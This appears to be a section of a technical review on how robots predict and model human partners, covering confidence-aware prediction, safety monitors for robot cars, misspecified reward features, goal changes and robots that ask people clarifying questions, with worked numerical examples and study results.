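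An agent that cooperates well may also be of little use as a predictor. Zhang and colleagues' network predicted people's next movements better than chance, and more accurately for people who scored well. Its estimate of a person's skill loosely matched how much experience they reported. This information is enough for deciding which pot to fill, but a robot arm at the lamp table needs an estimate of how likely a hand is to enter a particular space in the next half second. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that methods based on practice with a population don't define a model of the person, so a robot can't use them to predict behaviour or infer preferences.

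### What changed in each test

The Overcooked studies all concern unfamiliar partners, but they differ in what else changed and in whether people took part.

| Study | Who tested it | Was the kitchen new? | What the comparison varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 people online | No | Practice with a human clone or with programs |
| Laidlaw and Dragan | Recorded games between people; simulated partner for cooperation | Not for the clone; the hybrid used no human data | How the model treats repeated mistakes |
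| Gessler and colleagues | Programs only | No | Range of starting situations |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 people | No | Range of practice partners |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 people online | Yes, for their agent | Range of partners and kitchens |

The best-supported claim from tests with people is that an agent does worse if it has learned to expect a partner who plays exactly as it does. The noisily rational model also fails when people make consistent mistakes, at least when researchers use it to predict recorded games. The evidence that explicit models transfer better than learned predictors still comes from simulated drivers. In the closest test with people, which used Kim and colleagues' games for studying foresight, behaviour cloning was more accurate than every explicit model. However, the change of setting was mild because only the maps and traffic were new.

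### Language models as predictors of people

A large language model has learned from an enormous amount of text about what people do, including tasks that a particular robot has never seen, so it might suffer less from covariate shift than a network trained on a few hours of recordings. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025), a review, describes using language models as stand-ins for human reasoning as an emerging approach whose main difficulty is connecting that reasoning to what the robot senses from moment to moment. Language models have also often seen little data relevant to factory work. *STEP* (2026), a system that estimates an operator's task after they hand something over and then predicts the next steps, belongs to a line of work that compensates by supplying examples in the prompt.

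In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) have a language model write short programs that could explain a person's behaviour so far. For the lamp table, one program might be "after fitting a socket, reach for a switch". Each program predicts a single action, and the method allows a small probability ε that the person does something else. With ε = 0.1 and five possible actions, the observed action has a probability of 0.9 under a program that predicted it and 0.025 under one that predicted a different action, so one observation shifts the odds between the two programs by a factor of 36. The final prediction averages over the most probable programs.

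These programs fall between the two kinds of model. They contain a rule for choosing actions but don't have to represent what the person wants. Jha and colleagues argue that this suits routine behaviour, such as waiting for a green light, which can be predicted without working out the pedestrian's destination. Their method predicted behaviour up to 50% more accurately than the alternatives, which included behaviour cloning, a language model combined with inverse planning, and a language model that predicted actions directly.

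Some of the tests favoured the method. In the main grid world, ten hand-written programs generated the behaviour, and the method looks for explanations of that kind. In a household simulator, other language models generated the behaviour. The method also predicted the recorded actions of real people in the grid world about as accurately as other people could. But each person acted alone, so the result doesn't show how well the method predicts someone who is responding to a robot.

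Writing a person's behaviour as a program doesn't guarantee that it will predict them in a new situation, either. As with inferred rewards, "reach for a switch" and "reach right" can both fit the recorded reaches but predict different ones once someone swaps the trays. The language model's general knowledge may make it more likely to propose the sensible program, but the recorded reaches can't show which program is correct.

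Some evidence suggests that such predictions are useful with people. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) converts a language model's reasoning into a decision tree for playing Overcooked. In all five kitchens, people scored highest with the version that predicted their behaviour and explicitly used the prediction to choose its own action. They scored lowest, on average, with the version that made no prediction. Most of the differences were statistically significant. For example, when a soup is ready, an agent that expects the person to deliver it can start preparing onions for the next one. The result shows that prediction helps this agent, but the study doesn't compare the language model's predictions with those of an explicit model.

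Studies with robots have been narrower. *LLM-Handover* (2025) uses a language model to decide which part of an object a robot should hold, given what the person will do with it next. In a user study, people preferred these handovers and had to change their grip less often. This addresses the short-sighted grips in Dragan's mug example. The robot's knowledge of mugs helped here, without a detailed forecast of the person's movements.

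*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) tests more directly how much modelling the person helps. People and a robot each had a private view of the goal. One version of the robot estimated the person's hidden goal and passed the estimate to its planner and its conversation system, while another used the same language model and planner without the estimate. The study also included a policy trained by trial and error. It was a pilot with five people, so it could reliably detect only very large differences.

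No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared how well a language model and an explicit model predict the same people working with a physical robot on a task new to both models. The language model would not necessarily predict better. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) notes that when researchers use language models in place of human participants, the answers tend to be too positive, change with the wording of the prompt and match individuals poorly. The poor match to individuals matters most because a robot usually works with one particular person. Language models can also make correct predictions from superficial patterns, so *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026), a dataset of people working together, tests them separately on a person's next action and on what the person was thinking.

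Even a test with a physical robot may not measure prediction. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) tested a robot that used a language model to discuss with a person how to divide a task, and estimated how likely the person was to agree to help. Over 33 estimates from six sessions, the average error was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers compared each estimate with the share of requests the person had accepted so far, whereas a test of prediction would compare it with the person's next answer. If someone has agreed three times out of four, an estimate of 0.75 has zero error by the researchers' measure, even if the person is tired and about to refuse everything.

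## Noticing during an interaction that the model no longer fits

A robot can check each prediction against what the person does a moment later. If the person keeps doing things that were unlikely under the model, the robot can become more cautious even before it identifies the cause.

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) builds this check into the noisily rational model. Researchers usually treat β as a property of the person, but this paper treats it as the robot's confidence in its own model. Someone who sensibly walks around a puddle looks irrational to a robot that hasn't detected the puddle and predicts a straight path. A low β then means that the model explains the person badly, whatever the reason. The robot estimates β while the person moves, instead of calibrating it beforehand.

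### Updating the robot's confidence

The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them by Bayes' rule after every step the person takes. Two values are enough to show how this works. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.9 that β is high, meaning the model fits, and 0.1 that it is low. The person then swerves, which has a probability of 0.05 under the high β and 0.4 under the low one. The probability of the high β becomes

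0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.53

| Swerves so far | Probability of high β | Predicted chance that the next step is a swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.53 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 36% |

The last column averages the predictions under the two values of β, weighted by their current probabilities. A high β puts nearly all the probability along the direct path to the goal, while a low β spreads it in every direction, so the predicted region widens as the low β becomes more probable.

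The robot's confidence in its model returns more slowly than it falls. If an ordinary step is twice as likely under the high β as under the low one, the robot needs six such steps to bring the probability of the high β back from 0.12 to 0.9. A long spell of predictable walking also makes the robot slower to detect that the model no longer fits. If the probability of the high β starts at 0.99, it is still 0.61 after two swerves and drops to 0.16 only after the third. Fisac and colleagues reduce this delay by moving the probabilities slightly closer to equal after each observation, so that old evidence gradually counts for less.

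### The test with a drone

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people, then replayed them in a simulation where a drone had to cross the same room. Because the walks were recorded, the people couldn't react to the drone. The drone's planner rejected any point on its route where the predicted chance of a collision was above 1%. One version of the planner inferred β, while two others fixed it at 10 (always confident) and 0.05 (never confident).

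| What the person did | Closest distance to the person | Drone's travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Walked straight to a known goal | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Walked around a coffee spill the drone didn't know about | Largest with inferred β | Shortest with inferred β |
| Visited two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with inferred β |

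Wide predictions slow the robot down because they leave it fewer routes that count as safe. In the coffee-spill example, a drone with low confidence made a large detour, while the drone that inferred β deviated only slightly. Fisac and colleagues point out that a robot that had to avoid every place a person might conceivably go could hardly move, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

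Wide predictions weren't always safer, either. Around the coffee spill, the drone that was never confident came closer to people than the one that inferred β. The planner's 1% collision threshold may be part of the reason. The room was 3.66 metres across, and the drone counted as colliding when it was inside a 0.3-metre square centred on the person. If the person were equally likely to be anywhere in the room, the chance of a collision at any one point would be only about 0.7%, before allowing for errors in the drone's flight. A completely uncertain drone could therefore treat every route as acceptable. The planner also bases a route's risk only on its riskiest moment. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic, although frequent replanning helps.

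They also flew a real drone around a person, but only as a demonstration.

### How much warning the robot gets

The person in these tests walked at about 1 metre per second, four times the drone's top speed. If the robot gets a useful observation every 0.2 seconds, the two swerves in the example take 0.4 seconds, and the person walks 40 centimetres in that time. A hand reaching across the lamp table could move just as far, and the robot arm might already be in its way.

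Slow computation used to make this worse. According to *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, robots in earlier demonstrations had to move slowly because their predictions took so long, and they dealt with two people at most. The newer method runs on a graphics processor and simulates many possible futures in parallel, each with its own goal and value of β. It makes predictions 125 times a second, about 300 times faster than an equivalent method on an ordinary processor, and has been tested on a real robot moving among several people.

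A robot that computes faster still has to wait for the person to act in a way that shows the model is wrong. At about 120 measurements per second, a half-second swerve would span about 60 measurements, but they all record the same swerve. If the robot treated them as 60 independent pieces of evidence against its model, it would lose confidence in the model whenever someone stepped aside. A robot near people who can move into its path within a few tenths of a second also needs protection that doesn't depend on detecting an error first, such as a low speed limit.

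### When the person responds to the robot

The drone's model assumes that people ignore the robot, so a driver who slows down to let a robot car merge would look irrational. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines the confidence estimate with a leader-follower model. The robot car keeps a probability for each combination of role (the driver leads or follows) and β (0.1, 1 or 20).

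These probabilities adjust a safety monitor, a program that takes over from the robot car's planner when a crash is about to become unavoidable. A standard monitor guards against anything the other car could physically do, including deliberately ramming the robot car, so it takes over too often. Tian and colleagues' version ignores paths with a predicted probability below 0.001, which excludes many paths when the driver clearly leads or follows. If neither role fits, the lowest β becomes more probable and the monitor guards against the excluded paths again.

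Even a small probability that the other driver is choosing at random can make the robot fully cautious again. Suppose the robot considers 50 possible paths for the other car. A driver who chose at random would take each with a probability of 0.02. Once the robot assigns more than a 5% probability to such a driver, every path has a probability above 0.001, so the monitor guards against all of them.

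Tian and colleagues tested the monitor with simulated drivers, using 20 encounters for each combination of driver and road. The table shows how often each monitor overrode the planner:

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, standard monitor | Roundabout, adaptive monitor | Motorway, standard monitor | Motorway, adaptive monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the game well | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Plays it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
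| Distracted, never adjusts speed or steering | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

There were no collisions in any of these tests. The adaptive monitor intervened much less than the standard one when the model fitted, and almost as often when it didn't. Without the confidence estimate, the robot collided with the distracted driver in 25% of encounters at the roundabout. With the estimate and a model in which drivers ignore the robot, it had no collisions but overrode the planner about as often as the standard monitor, even with a cooperative driver. A robot that can detect its model's errors therefore still needs a good model, because it will be cautious nearly all the time if the model rarely fits.

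The researchers also replayed 200 encounters between human drivers, treating one car in each as the robot. The adaptive monitor flagged fewer encounters as unsafe than the standard one did, but it still flagged some ordinary human driving. No one drove with the monitor running, so the replays don't show how people would respond to a robot that suddenly took evasive action.

### When a consistent habit looks like noise

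A low β shows that the model fits badly, but not why. The short-sighted cart driver from the warehouse takes the slower route, the aisle, on 95% of trips. Suppose the robot assumes the driver has full foresight. It starts with a probability of 0.9 that β = 1, which gives the aisle a 5% chance on each trip, and 0.1 that β = 0, which gives it a 50% chance. After two trips through the aisle, the probability that β = 1 falls to 0.08.

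The robot has correctly detected a problem, but it now predicts only a 46% chance that the driver will take the aisle, which the driver almost always does. Observing more trips can't raise the prediction above 50%. The robot will keep both routes clear, which is safe but wastes space. To do better, it would need another model to switch to, such as one with a shorter planning horizon.

### When the person cares about something the robot can't represent

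*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) treats a low β as a sign that the robot's reward function lacks a feature. The robot estimates the reward weights and β together, with the overall size of the weights fixed so that values of β are comparable. If some set of weights explains the person's behaviour with a high β, the robot can learn from that behaviour. If β is low for every set of weights, the person may care about something that isn't among the robot's features.

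Twelve people guided a physical robot arm by hand as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's reward function covered efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop.

| What people tried to do | Could the robot represent it? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with a high β, for 10 of 12 demonstrations |
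| Keep the cup away from their body | No | A low β for every set of weights |
| The same, from another starting position | No | For some demonstrations, "avoid the laptop" with a high β |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

The last two rows show that the method can fail in opposite ways. When people started from a different position, some paths that avoided their body also avoided the laptop, so the robot confidently drew the wrong conclusion. With the table, the robot had the right feature, but people's natural movement still looked like noise because most of them lowered the cup gradually, while the robot's formula favoured pushing it down immediately and keeping it there.

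Bobu and colleagues also developed a faster version for corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving. It compares the push with the smallest one that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows about:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here β̂ is the estimate of β, u is the person's push, u* is the smallest equivalent push, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is how much they mind the effort. Suppose a straight downward push of strength 2 would lower the cup by 5 centimetres. If the person lowers it that far with a push of strength 2.2, the squared strengths differ by 0.84. If they push with strength 5, mainly to straighten a tilted cup, and also happen to lower it 5 centimetres, the squared strengths differ by 21. The estimate of β is then 25 times smaller, which suggests that they weren't trying to lower the cup. The robot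 changes its reward weights less when β̂ is low.

Another 12 people tested this with the physical arm. They corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle, and the robot either had or lacked the relevant feature. Everyone saw the ideal movement beforehand, so the results don't depend on personal taste. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β ended up closer to the ideal movement than one with a fixed β (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the two didn't differ significantly. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes with the robot that estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they didn't think it understood the task better. The p-value for the robot's movements is probably too small, because the test has 187 degrees of freedom from only 12 people.

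The robot avoided learning the wrong thing, but it couldn't learn what the person wanted. That may be acceptable for a tilted cup, but *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier version of the work, gives a worrying example in which a person pushes the arm because it is too close to them. A robot that treats the push as irrelevant may come just as close next time. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with someone could stop and ask for clarification instead.

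They also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong decision rule. Adding features doesn't solve the problem, because a longer list makes it more likely that some incorrect combination of features will explain a single demonstration. The robot then needs more demonstrations, in varied situations, to find that no single combination explains them all.

### When the person changes goals midway

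Someone's behaviour may also stop fitting the model because they have changed goals. In *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), the robot checks for this directly, using a list of possible goals and many of the action sequences that achieve them. At the lamp table, a person who fetches a base and a socket could be building a desk lamp. If they then fetch a ceiling hook, and no lamp on the list needs all three parts, the robot infers that they have changed goals. It then looks for earlier actions that fit with fetching the hook. A hanging lamp needs a socket but no base, so the robot keeps the socket as evidence and disregards the base.

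The robot tracks up to three such sets of past actions because it can't be sure which ones still matter. It also chooses actions that make the person's goal clearer. It does jobs that many goals share, such as fetching a screwdriver, and leaves the person the steps that distinguish one goal from another.

Ghose and colleagues tested this on 870 pairs of recipes, with a simulated cook who could switch from one to the other. Their method settled on the new recipe sooner than an earlier method that relied on the most recent actions, and the cook and robot wasted fewer steps. It also did better when the cook made a mistake on 10% of steps, which matters because a mistake can look like a change of goal. At that error rate, a cook who takes 14 steps has a 77% chance of making at least one mistake.

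The only test with a real person and a physical robot was a single case in which one of the researchers switched from making a berry smoothie to making a fruit parfait. The robot detected the change when the researcher put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The earlier method didn't adjust until the last step.

The method needs a complete list of goals, and it assumes that the person and the robot take turns and never repeat an action. It also can't detect a change while the person's actions still fit the old goal. The robot took 2 to 5 seconds to choose each action, which may be fast enough for cooking but is far too slow to avoid a collision.

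### Asking about the feature the robot is unsure of

A robot that has narrowed down the problem can ask the person about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider people who care about several things but can't attend to them all while demonstrating a task. Someone carrying a full coffee cup past a laptop might concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget about the laptop. The robot's model therefore gives each feature its own β:

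P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ)

where φᵢ is the value of feature i on the path and θᵢ is how much the person cares about it. If βᵢ is near zero, the feature has almost no influence on the demonstration, however large θᵢ is. The robot can't tell from the demonstrations whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it.

The robot can, however, identify which features to ask about. If people control a feature carefully, it should vary little from one demonstration to the next. The robot compares the variation it observes with the variation simulated demonstrators produce when they attend to a feature and when they ignore it. It then names the neglected feature and requests new demonstrations that focus on it. In simulation, this usually recovered the true reward function faster than asking about random features.

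Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a physical robot arm to carry a mug. Everyone knew the four aims, which were to keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from electronics and away from people. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions. The score is the average change in the true reward of the paths the robot chose after learning from them, where 1 is the full range from the worst available path to the best:

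| How the robot asked | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Requested a demonstration without guidance | −0.018 |
| First showed how it would do the task | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

Naming the feature did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), but the gain was only about 2% of the range. It also depended on the robot giving the named feature more weight when learning from the new demonstrations, on the assumption that people had attended to it. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations changed the reward by −0.017, no better than the others. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant, so naming the feature helped mainly by giving the robot a reason to weight the demonstrations differently.

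People tried to follow the request, and most said they had emphasised the named feature. But "uncertain about distance to the laptop" was ambiguous. Some people demonstrated a safe working distance, while others moved the mug as far away as they could, so the named distance varied more between people than it did without guidance. If the robot had pooled these demonstrations and applied its own test, it might have inferred that people were neglecting the feature it had named. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce people's workload, and only five of the 12 preferred it.

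A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced the extra demonstrations with choices between two simulated paths. The robot kept what it had learned about well-demonstrated features but discarded its conclusions about the neglected one, so its questions focused on that feature. Another 12 people answered ten questions for each of two tasks. Discarding the unreliable conclusions and telling people which feature to focus on each improved the inferred reward function (p < 0.001 for both), and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. People rated the physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 for the group who had given demonstrations after hearing the feature named.

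Asking too many questions about one feature can make the robot perform worse. In simulations where demonstrators had neglected only one feature, the robot's performance peaked after a few focused questions and then declined. The answers taught it how people felt about the neglected feature, but not how to balance that feature against the others.

In both studies with people, the researchers told the robot which feature was missing from the demonstrations. The results therefore don't show what happens when the robot's diagnosis is wrong and it asks about the table while the person is worried about the laptop. The robot can ask only about features it already has. If those don't include distance from the person's body, it can report that it doesn't understand a push, but the person will have to explain why they pushed.
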